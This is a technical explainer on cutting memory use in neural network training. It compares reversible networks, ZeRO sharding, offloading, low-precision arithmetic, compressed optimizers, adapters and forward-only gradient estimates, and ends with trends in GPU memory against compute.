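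In *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training*, Hascoet, Febvre and colleagues (2019) measured how much rounding errors hurt accuracy by training the same image classifiers with stored and with reconstructed activations. When they reversed every operation separately, including normalization, errors built up and accuracy fell as the networks got deeper, while networks that stored their activations kept improving. Normalization caused much of the problem because it shrinks some channels in the forward pass, so the reverse pass has to magnify them, along with any error they have picked up.

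Hascoet and colleagues reversed whole blocks of layers by subtraction, much as the midpoint network does, and the rounding errors were negligible. They tested only small images (the CIFAR-10 dataset), but this is good evidence that rounding is manageable if the network's design accounts for it. Gal and colleagues add that training tolerates noisy data anyway.

#### What reversibility saves and costs

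Depth is only part of the memory problem for large images. Hascoet and colleagues calculated the memory needed per input pixel to train ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, and reversible versions of it. The ordinary ResNet-18 needed 1,928 bytes per pixel, and the block-reversible version needed 640. For a batch of 32 images of 240 × 240 pixels, the total fell from 3.81 GB to 1.19 GB.

The reversible network still needs 640 bytes per pixel because all the activations inside a block must stay in memory while that block is processed. Memory use peaks at the first block, where the image is still at its highest resolution. A hybrid that also reversed the individual operations inside each block needed 352 bytes per pixel, but it required two extra forward passes instead of one. By these figures, training on a single 4K video frame would take 17 GB with the ordinary network, 5.7 GB with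 the reversible one and 3.1 GB with the hybrid.

Gal and colleagues' estimate of 30 to 50 percent more time comes from running f one extra time for each layer. Checkpointing adds about the same work because it also runs each layer forward once more, so the advantage over checkpointing is lower memory use.

The main drawback is that a builder has to design the network to be reversible, so the exact gradient is that of a different network from the ordinary one. Gal and colleagues made an existing 1.1-billion-weight language model reversible by training it on 80,000 more examples to imitate its original outputs. Fitting a reversible model in memory does not show how well it performs.

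*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes reversible training at a much larger scale, on a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion weights. This kind of model stores many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. Its builders trained it on sequences of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, long enough for activations to strain the GPUs' memory. Choosing which sub-networks to use and predicting several tokens at once added more activations.

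### Splitting the training state across chips

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, and the GPUs then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. This divides the computation but wastes memory. Eight GPUs training a model with 70 billion weights would each need 840 GB of training state, and seven of the eight copies would be redundant.

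ZeRO, the sharding method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the redundant copies. *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages, each of which splits more of the training state across the GPUs. The table shows these stages for the 70-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, at 12 bytes per weight.

| Stage | What each GPU holds in full | What the GPUs split | Training state on each GPU |
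|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | Everything | Nothing | 840 GB |
| ZeRO-1 | Weights and gradients | Optimizer state | 350 GB |
| ZeRO-2 | Weights | Optimizer state and gradients | 228 GB |
| ZeRO-3 | Nothing | Everything | 105 GB |

An Nvidia Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so the model would fit from ZeRO-2 onwards, though ZeRO-2 leaves only 60 GB for activations.

In ZeRO-3, no GPU stores a complete layer when the step begins. Just before a layer runs, every GPU collects the layer's missing weights from the others, computes on its own examples, and discards the borrowed weights. The GPUs collect the weights again for the backward pass. They then add up their gradients, and each GPU uses the totals for its own share of the weights to update that share. The result is the same as with full copies because the GPUs use the same weights and add up the same gradients.

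ZeRO-3 requires more communication than ordinary data parallelism, which needs two rounds in each step, one to add up the gradients and one to send the totals to every GPU. ZeRO-3 needs three: one to collect weights for the forward pass, one to collect them again for the backward pass, and one to add up the gradients. Maurya and colleagues therefore put its communication at 1.5 times the ordinary amount. With 140 GB of weights, each GPU would exchange about 420 GB per step instead of 280 GB. Whether this slows training depends on the speed of the links between GPUs and how long each GPU spends computing.

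Sharding was already practical in 2019, when Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a model with more than 100 billion weights on 400 GPUs. Training speed grew faster than the number of GPUs, because splitting the state among more GPUs leaves each one more memory for examples, which lets it work more efficiently.

ZeRO does not split activations. Data parallelism requires each GPU to process at least one whole scan, so adding GPUs this way does not help a builder whose single scan does not fit on one. Pipeline and tensor parallelism do divide the activations. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, but the GPUs with the earliest layers have to hold their activations longest because the backward pass reaches them last. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which then have to exchange data within every layer.

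All forms of sharding also work by combining the memory of many GPUs, so they don't help a builder who has only one.

### Keeping the training state in host memory

Offloading stores training data in the host computer's main memory instead of on more GPUs. Its simplest form moves only Adam's running averages, which take up two thirds of the 12 bytes per parameter and aren't used in the forward or backward pass. The host processor then updates the weights, because the update takes little arithmetic but reads a lot of data, and sending that data to the GPU and back would take longer.

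Maurya and colleagues measured how much offloading the optimizer state slows training of a 20-billion-weight model. A step took 0.4 seconds with everything on the GPUs, 3.7 seconds (about nine times as long) with the optimizer state in host memory, and 67 seconds (about 170 times as long) with it on disk. In their tests with larger models, reading and writing the disk took 99 percent of the update time. Their own system, which also uses a computing centre's shared storage and cuts needless copying, made steps 2.5 times faster than the leading existing software, but offloading to disk is still very slow.

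#### Streaming one layer at a time

MegaTrain, the system from Yuan and colleagues, moves the weights and gradients to host memory too. One training step runs as follows:

1. The host copies the first layer's weights to one of two buffers on the GPU. While the GPU computes that layer, the host copies the second layer's weights to the other buffer.
2. When the GPU finishes a layer, it frees that buffer for the next set of weights. At regular intervals it keeps a checkpoint of the activations.
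3. After the last layer, the GPU computes the loss.
4. For the backward pass, the GPU takes the last block of layers, streams their weights in again, and recomputes the block's activations from its checkpoint.
5. The GPU then works through the block from last layer to first, and sends each layer's gradients to the host as soon as they are ready.
6. The host processor updates the weights.

MegaTrain therefore combines offloading with checkpointing and has the overhead of both. Its two buffers let the GPU compute while data is moving. Without them, throughput fell by 31 percent in Yuan and colleagues' test.

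In *Horizon-LM*, Yuan and colleagues explain that this works well only if copying one layer's weights takes no longer than computing the layer next to it. A 72-billion-weight model with 80 layers has about 1.8 GB of weights per layer, which take about 70 milliseconds to copy over a common type of link at 26 GB per second. At 250 trillion operations per second, the GPU spends about 7 microseconds per token on that layer's forward pass, so a batch needs nearly 10,000 tokens to keep the GPU busy during the copy.

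The amount of data moved does not depend on the number of tokens, which explains much of the gap between MegaTrain's results and the ninefold slowdown that Maurya and colleagues found. Offloading added 3.3 seconds to their 0.4-second step. With a 7-billion-weight model, MegaTrain processed about 160,000 tokens per step in 27 seconds, and an extra 3.3 seconds would have lengthened that step by only an eighth. People who train with small batches would not get this benefit.

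#### How far streaming goes

Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-weight model on one H200 GPU. Its training state took 1.44 TB, which nearly filled the host's 1.5 TB of memory and was about ten times the GPU's 141 GB.

In another experiment, on a different Nvidia chip, the GH200, the memory allocated on the GPU stayed at 3.83 GB as a model grew from 28 layers to 180 at the same width. Throughput fell 20 percent, from 284 to 227 trillion operations per second. An older offloading system based on ZeRO had dropped to 43 trillion at 84 layers and ran out of memory with more layers.

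The 3.83 GB excludes the activations for a full batch. With those, GPU memory use was about 76 GB in a related test. Width affects GPU memory use much more than depth does, because the GPU has to hold whole layers. When Yuan and colleagues made the layers five times as wide, the allocation rose from 3.83 GB to 53.6 GB.

Streaming did not reduce accuracy. A 7-billion-weight model adapted to mathematics problems with MegaTrain answered 88.99 percent correctly, compared with 88.91 percent after ordinary training in PyTorch. A difference this small is expected because both methods compute the same gradient.

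MegaTrain could also train the 7-billion-weight model on a sequence of 512,000 tokens on one GH200 by splitting part of each layer's work into chunks. Memory no longer prevented training at that length, but the step took 871 seconds, nearly four times the 236 seconds for a sequence half as long, because attention compares every token with every other.

The speedup over older offloading systems depends on the machine. With a 14-billion-weight model, MegaTrain was 1.84 times as fast as the ZeRO-based system on the GH200, which has an unusually fast link between the host and the GPU. On an older A100 with an ordinary link, both *Horizon-LM* and *MegaTrain* report a speedup of about 12 times. The same group wrote both papers, and their figures for the depth test are identical, so *Horizon-LM* should not count as independent confirmation.

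#### Computing from host memory directly

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, also start from the problem of idle GPUs. They found that under ZeRO-Offload, the best-known system for keeping optimizer state in host memory, the GPU was busy only about 63 percent of the time. Most of the idle time came while weights arrived at the start of a step and while the last gradients left at the end.

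The MemFerry system uses a GPU's ability to read host memory directly, without first copying the data to its own memory. This is slow, but it suits layers that have many weights and need little arithmetic, such as the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. While the GPU computes those layers from host memory, the weights of the other layers load in the background.

MemFerry ran 1.32 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average, and up to 1.68 times as fast. A version that also writes gradients straight to host memory could train models 1.52 times as large. Yao and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and the speedup shrank with model size, from 1.37 times at 1 billion weights to 1.26 times at 6.7 billion. They did not compare MemFerry with MegaTrain, which is built for models many times too large to fit on the GPU. MemFerry looks most useful for models that nearly fit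 on the GPU.

#### Offloading activations

The software can also send activations to host memory, but for scans this is often slower than recomputing them. Fetching the 8.6 GB of activations that one layer produces for a full scan takes about 0.33 seconds over a 26 GB-per-second link. Recomputing them takes about 7 trillion operations, or 0.03 seconds at 250 trillion operations per second. Even if the GPU reached only a tenth of that speed, recomputing would be as fast as fetching.

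The GH200's host memory can deliver up to 512 GB per second, which would cut the fetch to about 0.02 seconds. A builder with this machine could keep dozens of full-resolution layers in its 480 GB of host memory and lose little time. For most other builders, checkpointing or a reversible design is the better way to save activation memory.

### When saving memory also saves time

All four methods add work to each training step, but some teams have found that training got faster. GPUs do many calculations at once, and a small batch may leave some of that capacity unused. Some work, such as exchanging gradients between GPUs, also stays the same whatever the batch size. If the freed memory allows a larger batch, the GPU may process more examples per second even though it does more work for each one.

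Gal and colleagues found that reversible networks had a larger speed advantage at greater depth. At 16 layers, an ordinary network could process 326 examples at once and a reversible one 1,550, and the reversible network processed 21 percent more examples per second. At 96 layers, the ordinary network could process only 52 examples at once and the reversible one 874. Each step of the reversible network took more than eight times as long, but it still processed twice as many examples per second. They compared both batch size and speed with those of a network that stored all its activations, so checkpointing might have delivered some of the same gain.

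Liu, Jha and Cheung (2023) are more sceptical. In *An Evaluation of Memory Optimization Methods for Training Neural Networks*, they tested checkpointing, moving activations to host memory, and compressing activations on five models with one Nvidia V100 GPU. The methods increased the largest possible batch by 1.8 to 11.2 times, depending on the model, but their best speed was on average only 44 to 77 percent of ordinary training speed. Checkpointing was faster than ordinary training on only one model, by 9 percent. Reporting only the increase in batch size can therefore make a method that slows training look like a success.

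Checkpointing sped up training when ordinary training was badly short of memory. For the language model BERT, it barely changed the best training speed at 36 layers but raised it by 32 percent at 48 layers. It also made a 24-layer BERT train 1.7 times as fast on eight GPUs, though it slowed the same model on one GPU. With eight GPUs, the larger batches that checkpointing allowed meant the GPUs spent less of their time exchanging gradients.

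Saving memory sometimes made training more expensive. Liu and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-weight language model on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs. Full checkpointing let the model fit on four GPUs, but each step then cost more than a step on eight GPUs without checkpointing, because the extra computing time outweighed the saving on hardware. They got the best balance of cost and speed by splitting more of the work along the sequence of tokens, a form of sharding that added no computation or communication in their setup.

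Processing more examples per second also does not guarantee that training finishes sooner. Hascoet and colleagues could fit the entire CIFAR-10 dataset into one batch using 18 GB of memory, but they describe training with such batches on a small dataset as very inefficient. The higher throughput helps only if the builder would have wanted the larger batch anyway.

The table sets out the four methods, with the scan and the 70-billion-weight model as examples.

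| Method | What it saves | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation checkpointing | Activations, from 100 layers' worth to about 20 in a 100-layer network | Up to 33% more computation | Saves little in shallow networks (86 GB to 60 GB for the scan), and cannot go below the needs of one layer |
| Reversible network | Activations, which stop growing with depth | 30 to 50% more time | The builder must design or convert the network, rounding errors can grow, and one block must still fit |
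| Sharding (ZeRO-3) | Training state, from 840 GB to 105 GB per GPU with eight GPUs | 1.5 times the communication, and more GPUs | Does not split the activations of a single scan |
| Offloading | Training state on the GPU, down to a few layers at a time | From little with large batches to 9 times the step time with small ones, and about 170 times with disk | Host memory runs out, and the GPU must still hold the activations of the layer it is working on |

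## Saving memory by approximating the training step

Sharding and offloading change where the 840 GB of training state for a 70-billion-weight model is stored, but they do not reduce it. Reducing it requires changing the calculation, by using fewer bits for each number, keeping less information in the optimizer, training only some of the weights, or estimating the gradient without a backward pass. These changes may make the finished model worse, and short experiments on small models can miss the damage. So it matters whether anyone has used these methods to train a large model from scratch or only to adapt an existing one.

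In 2019, Sohoni and colleagues combined four methods: 16-bit numbers, small groups of examples, activation checkpointing, and a network with most of its weights held at zero. By their calculation, this cut the memory for training an image classifier by a factor of about 60, from 404.8 MB to 6.7 MB, while accuracy fell from 94.4 to 94.0 percent. But the classifier had only about 1.5 million weights, and much of the saving came from activations, which checkpointing reduces without approximation. On a translation model, the methods cut memory by a factor of 8.7, and smaller ordinary networks did better than networks with most weights held at zero.

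### Fewer bits for each number

Nvidia's recent chips can multiply 4-bit numbers. These can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, so the software stores numbers in blocks of 16 that share a scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, the scale is 0.15, because 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. In the same block, 0.5 is rounded to 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and 0.02 is rounded to zero.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia (2025) used this format to train a 12-billion-weight language model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, against 62.62 percent for the same model trained with 8-bit numbers. The NVFP4 model's loss ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher, and it scored lower on coding (56.7 against 59.5 percent), a gap Nvidia suspects is noise in the tests.

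Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved the method and compared it with 16-bit training over a trillion tokens. The loss was within 1.2 percent of the 16-bit loss for a model with 8 billion weights and within 0.81 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15 percent of their layers in 16 bits. When the team used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the versions also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and some that started out ahead ended up worse. Most of the other methods below have had much shorter tests.

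This is strong evidence that 4-bit arithmetic can train a new model, but the arithmetic does little to shrink the training state. Nvidia kept the main copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's averages in 32 bits, which comes to 16 bytes per weight. The main gain is speed, since the newest of the chips do 4-bit arithmetic up to six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

Weights are harder to store in fewer bits than Adam's running averages. Software can store both averages in 8 bits each, which cuts the training state from 12 bytes per weight to 6, and *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as matching the 32-bit optimizer. With weights, rounding can erase small updates, which is why training usually keeps a 32-bit master copy. Suppose the second weight in the three-layer example has to be a multiple of 0.125. The update takes it from 0.5 to 0.452, which rounds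 back to 0.5. If the gradient stays the same, later updates are lost too, and the weight never moves.

Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, remove the master copy and put the rounding error into the optimizer's running average of the gradient, which takes up memory anyway. For a simple optimizer that keeps only this average, the rule is

m ← m + (1/η)(1 − 1/β)·e

where m is the average, η the step size, β the share of the old average kept at each step, and e the rounding error. In the example, e is −0.048 and η is 0.001. If β is 0.9 and the average starts at 48, the rule adds 5.3 to it. The next attempted update is therefore 0.0528 instead of 0.048. The attempts keep growing, and the fifth is large enough to move the weight to 0.375.

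Nikdan and colleagues trained an 800-million-weight model from scratch with 8-bit weights and no master copy. Its loss was 2.540, compared with 2.531 for 16-bit training with a master copy and 2.947 for 8-bit weights without the correction. They calculated that memory fell from 12 bytes per weight to 9, not counting gradients. The largest model they trained from scratch had 2.1 billion weights. They also adapted an existing 16-billion-weight model using 4-bit weights and matched the usual method on six benchmarks.

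### Optimizers that remember less

Adam's two averages take up 560 GB of the 840 GB of training state. GaLore, from Zhao and colleagues, shrinks them by using a regularity in the gradients. A layer's weights form an m × n matrix, and so do its gradients. If the columns of the gradient matrix are all close to combinations of r basic columns, the optimizer only needs to track those r columns. The number r is called the rank.

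GaLore works as follows, for each layer:

1. Every 200 steps or so, find the r directions that capture the most of the current gradient G, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition. Store them as a matrix P with m rows and r columns.
2. At every step, compute the small matrix R = PᵀG, which has r rows and n columns.
3. Keep Adam's two running averages for R instead of G, and use them to work out a small update, N.
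4. Multiply by P to get an update of the full size, PN, and apply it to the weights.

For example, suppose a two-by-two gradient has rows (6, 8) and (3, 4) when GaLore chooses its directions, with r = 1. The first row is exactly twice the second, so a single direction, with entries in the ratio 2 to 1, captures the whole gradient. Suppose the gradient then changes to (6, 8) and (3, 5). Projecting it onto that direction and multiplying back gives (6, 8.4) and (3, 4.2). The first row is still twice the second, because GaLore discards the part of the gradient that doesn't fit this ratio until it next chooses its directions.

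For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, Adam stores 33.6 million numbers. With r = 1,024, GaLore stores 4.2 million for P and 8.4 million for the averages, which is 62.5 percent less than Adam in total. GaLore still has to compute the full gradient, but the software can update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discard it.

Zhao and colleagues calculated that training a 7-billion-weight Llama model normally takes at least 58 GB. With 8-bit averages, GaLore needed 22 GB, so the model could be trained on one RTX 4090 consumer GPU, with at most about 500 tokens per step. In a separate test on a 1-billion-weight model, training with GaLore was 17 percent slower than with 8-bit Adam.

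With GaLore, a 7-billion-weight model trained from scratch on 19.7 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 14.65, against 14.61 for 8-bit Adam. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. *GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same size on 500 billion tokens. GaLore was slightly behind 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens and finished level with it.

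This is the best evidence that a small-state optimizer can train a model from scratch. But the team used 256 H100 GPUs, so the run tested quality rather than training with scarce memory. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on two GPUs with sharding, GaLore reduced memory per GPU by only 6 percent, from 77.64 GB to 72.84 GB.

#### How good the comparisons are

A memory-saving optimizer can appear to match Adam because Adam was poorly tuned. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdamPM*, tuned Adam's step size carefully before comparing. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. Their method shares one squared-gradient average among a group of neighbouring weights, since this average affects only the size of each change. The gradient average also sets the direction, and sharing it made models much worse. With groups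 of eight, storing the averages for a 70-billion-weight model would take 315 GB instead of 560 GB.

The table gives results for models with 1 to 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch on 13.1 billion tokens. Ji and colleagues took the GaLore and APOLLO figures from the original papers. APOLLO is similar to GaLore but chooses its directions at random.

| Optimizer | Weights and optimizer state | Perplexity |
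|---|---|---|
| Adam, tuned | 7.48 GB | 14.83 |
| AdamPM, groups of eight | 5.30 GB | 14.73 |
| GaLore | 4.38 GB | 15.64 |
| APOLLO | 4.38 GB | 14.20 |

Zhao and colleagues compared GaLore with a weaker Adam run, with a perplexity of 15.56, so GaLore seemed only 0.5 percent worse. Compared with the tuned Adam run, it is about 5 percent worse. APOLLO's perplexity is better than tuned Adam's, so compression does not always reduce quality, but none of these models is large. *Taming Momentum* (2026) reports that its compressed optimizer beat the alternatives at every size, though its largest model trained from scratch has 1 billion weights.

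GaLore also has a systematic bias, because it always drops the part of the gradient outside its chosen directions. In *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a small problem in which random noise was stronger than the real signal and filled 12 directions, as many as GaLore kept. GaLore never found the solution. Their fix picks some layers at random for a while and updates them with the part of the gradient that GaLore would have dropped, scaled up so that the errors cancel on average. It solved the problem with the same amount of memory.

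According to *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026), the drawback is that the random draw can pick every layer at once, in which case the method saves no memory. The hardware must have enough memory for the most demanding training step, so a builder short of memory could not rely on the average saving.

#### Doing without an optimizer state

The three-layer example used the simplest optimizer, which subtracts a fixed fraction of each gradient and stores nothing between steps. Most people think this optimizer trains language models badly. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi et al., 2025) found that it works much better when each step uses a single example. A 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way from scratch did as well as one trained with Adam on batches of 512.

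That Adam run used default settings, while the simple optimizer used the best of four step sizes. When the team tuned both on a 124-million-weight model, the simple optimizer did slightly worse. Adafactor, which stores one number per row and one per column of a weight matrix, matched tuned Adam. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, that is 8,192 numbers instead of Adam's 33.6 million.

These results depend on small batches, which large clusters cannot use efficiently. Marek and colleagues say one GPU may need only a few thousand tokens per step to stay busy, but a large cluster can need many millions. The approach therefore suits people with one GPU, who are the least able to train a large model from scratch.

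*Monarch-Muon* (2026) replaces some weight matrices with products of smaller blocks, which shrinks the weights and gradients as well as the optimizer state. With these blocks, the Muon optimizer reached a lower loss than Adam. Both optimizers were tested with the same blocks, so the comparison does not measure how much quality is lost by using the blocks.

### Adapters over frozen weights

A builder who already has a good model can leave its weights alone and train a small correction. In the most popular version, LoRA, each weight matrix becomes

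W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen original, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Only A and B, the adapters, need gradients and running averages. The backward pass still needs activations, so adapters do little for someone training on large scans.

A layer with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16 has (4,096 + 4,096) × 16 = 131,072 trained weights, one for every 128 in the original matrix. The original weights stay frozen, so the software can also quantise them (round them to fewer bits) without losing any updates. The table uses 12 bytes for each trained weight.

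| Method | Trained weights in the layer | Memory for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with Adam | 16,777,216 | 201 MB |
| Adapters over frozen 16-bit weights | 131,072 | 35 MB |
| Adapters over frozen 4-bit weights | 131,072 | 10 MB |

Adapters save memory by limiting what training can change. The correction BA has rank at most r, here 16, so all its columns are combinations of the same 16 columns. That may be enough to teach a trained model a new task, but a model built from scratch starts with random numbers in W₀, and a low-rank correction cannot replace them. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight model from scratch this way, with the rank raised to 512, and got a perplexity of 19.21, against 15.56 for ordinary training. Periodically merging the adapters into the weights and starting new ones improved this only to 18.33.

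Adapters often score slightly lower than training all the weights when adapting models, too. On a standard set of language tasks, RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, averaged 85.93 with adapters and 86.28 when Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights. *Taming Momentum* reports a larger shortfall on Llama 3.1 8B, where its optimizer beat standard adapters by 3.14 points. Marek and colleagues suggest training all the weights with Adafactor and a small batch, which takes about as much memory as adapters over 16-bit weights. LightningLM uses adapters over quantised experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

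### Updating one block at a time

Another way to train fewer weights at a time is to freeze most of the layers, train one block for a while, and then move on to the next. If only the second weight in the three-layer example is training, its gradient is still exactly 48, but the software needs running averages for one weight instead of three. It can also throw away activations from the layers before the block, because the learning signal doesn't have to go back through them.

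In *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a third of each model at a time, and peak memory fell by more than 45 percent. Models needed 1.39 times as many passes through the data on average, and 2.89 times in the worst case. Training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on one A100 GPU instead of two took 26 hours instead of 18, but the cost fell from $43.74 to $31.22.

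According to the paper's summary, training 7-billion-weight models on A100 and A800 GPUs costs about a third of the usual amount, but the runs the paper lists show savings of only 29 to 41 percent. A 2-billion-weight model already fitted on one A100 with ordinary training, and training it in blocks raised the cost from $49.59 to $116.53. The method saves money only when it lets the builder rent fewer or cheaper GPUs.

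Block-wise training matched or beat ordinary training on the 7-billion-weight models. On Wikipedia text, for example, its perplexity was 65.68, against 66.84 for ordinary training. But the datasets were small and perplexity was very high, so neither method had produced a good language model. Ordinary training did better on a larger collection of web text, where a model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 28.7, against 30.7 with block-wise training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have therefore shown that large models can fit in memory and start to learn with block-wise training, but they are far from showing that it can produce a competitive model.

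### Training without stored activations

The methods described so far mainly shrink the training state. Three others avoid storing activations for a backward pass through the whole network. This would help most with scans and video.

The first approach gives each layer, or each small group of layers, its own loss. The layer computes its output, compares it with a local target, updates its weights and frees its activations before the next layer starts, so activation memory doesn't grow with depth. The target is hard to choose. In the three-layer example, the backward pass uses the weights of the second and third layers to determine that the first layer's output of 6 is too high. A local loss doesn't use those weights, so a layer may learn to produce output that later layers cannot use. The best-known experiments with local losses use networks far smaller than today's language models.

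Forward-mode gradient methods use the real loss but compute its slope in only one direction at a time. The computer picks a random direction v, which has one number for each weight, and during the forward pass it tracks how every activation would change if the weights moved along v. This gives the slope of the loss in that direction, which the computer multiplies by v to estimate the gradient.

The true gradient in the three-layer example is (8, 48, 6). If v is (1, −1, 1), the slope is 8 − 48 + 6 = −34, and the estimate is (−34, 34, −34), which has two of the three signs wrong. The estimate averages to exactly (8, 48, 6) over all eight ways of choosing the signs in v, but it may be badly wrong on any one step.

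The third method gets the same slope from the losses alone. It moves all the weights a little way along v, runs the network, moves them the same distance the other way, and runs it again:

g = [L(w + εv) − L(w − εv)] / (2ε) × v, then w ← w − ηg

Here L is the loss, w the weights, ε a small distance and η the step size. With ε = 0.01, the two losses in the example are 1.672 and 2.352, which gives a slope of −33.98, close to the exact value of −34. Only the loss has to be kept from each run, and the software can regenerate v from a random seed, so training takes about as much memory as running the network.

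The noise comes from the other weights. If every entry of v is 1 or −1, the estimate for one weight is its true gradient plus the gradients of all the other weights, each with a random sign. The average squared error for that weight is the sum of the other weights' squared gradients. Adding this up over d weights gives

average squared error = (d − 1) × (squared length of the true gradient)

The squared error is twice the squared length of the gradient for a model with three weights, and about 7 billion times the squared length for one with 7 billion. Averaging over many random directions divides the error by the number of directions, but each direction requires two more forward passes. Taking smaller steps also controls the noise, but in the worst case training then needs about d times as many steps, where d is the number of weights.

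The increase in steps is smaller if the loss is sensitive to only a few combinations of weights. That may be why the best-known uses of loss differences on large language models adapt models that have already been trained in the ordinary way. Networks for scans have far fewer weights, but still too many for this method to be fast. Ten of the convolutional layers from the full-scan example have about 277,000 weights in total, so the worst case is about 277,000 times as many steps as ordinary training. Each forward pass would also still have to hold a layer's input and output in memory, which takes about 17 GB for the full scan.

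## Whether newer chips will remove the limit

Most memory-saving methods would be unnecessary if chips gained enough memory. Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU held 40 GB in 2020 and holds 288 GB in 2026, so builders who waited got seven times the capacity without changing their software. But the chips also got faster, and people use extra speed to train larger models on larger inputs. So whether waiting solves the problem depends partly on how much memory chips have relative to their speed.

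The table gives peak speeds in petaflops, where one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Real training does not reach these speeds.

| Chip | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | 16-bit speed (petaflops) | GB per 16-bit petaflop | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | GB per 8-bit petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, first version (2020) | 40 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.31 | 128 | – | – |
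| Nvidia A100, second version (2020) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.31 | 256 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 0.99 | 81 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2.3 | 79 | 4.6 | 39 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | – | – | 4.6 | 42 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2.5 | 114 | 5.0 | 57 |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | – | 6.3 | 34 |
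| AMD MI455X (2026) | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 5.0 | 86 | 20.1 | 21 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4.0 | 72 | 17.5 | 16 |

Most of the figures come from the makers' specifications. Nvidia lists the A100's speed directly but gives the H100's speed assuming that half the numbers in the calculation are zero, so the table shows half that speed. The MI355X row combines figures from AMD's brochure and product page.

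The B200 row relies on comparisons with the MI355X. AMD lists the B200's memory as 180 GB, and Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that the MI355X has the same bandwidth as the B200 and 1.1 times its speed. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives Ironwood's speed for a group of 9,216 chips, and Tom's Hardware compares Ironwood's memory with the TPU 8t's. The table halves the TPU 8t's 4-bit speed because Gupta and Mugazambi say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles throughput.

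### Memory per unit of speed

At 16 bits, the ratio goes up and down. It rises when makers add memory to an existing processor, as they often do. Nvidia did this with the second A100 and with the H200, which has the H100's processor with 141 GB, raising the ratio from 81 to 143. The ratio falls when the next generation brings a faster processor. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the B300 with 288 GB. Rubin, which came later, has the same capacity but a much faster processor, and its ratio of 72 is the lowest in the table.

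The fall in memory per petaflop is much clearer at 8 bits, from 40 GB in 2022 to 16 and 21 GB in 2026. At 4 bits, Rubin has only 8 GB per petaflop. This matters for language models because faster arithmetic does not shrink the training state, as Nvidia's 4-bit training run showed.

The trend is expensive for builders who need memory more than speed. The 840 GB of training state for a 70-billion-weight model would fit on eleven 80 GB A100s, which together run at 3.4 petaflops. It would also fit on three Rubins, but together they run at 12 petaflops, so the builder has to pay for 3.5 times as much speed to hold the same training state.

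The largest training runs can still fit in memory as the ratio of memory to compute falls. Nvidia projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take a quarter as many Rubins as previous-generation GPUs. Each Rubin has 1.6 times as much HBM as a B200, so the cluster would have only about 40 percent as much in total. At 12 bytes per weight, the training state would be 120 TB, which fits on 417 Rubins, and the run would probably need thousands of GPUs for their speed alone.

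### Capacity has grown more slowly than bandwidth

Rubin has 12.8 times the 16-bit speed, 12.3 times the memory bandwidth and 7.2 times the memory capacity of the first A100, but only 3.6 times the capacity of the 80 GB A100.

AMD's latest chips show how memory bandwidth can grow faster than capacity. According to AMD, the MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM and the MI355X has 8. Each stack holds 36 GB in both chips, so the extra capacity comes entirely from the extra stacks. But each new stack has twice as many data connections and delivers 1.9 TB per second instead of 1. The MI455X has 1.5 times the memory capacity of the MI355X and 2.9 times the bandwidth, and it computes 4 times as fast at 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

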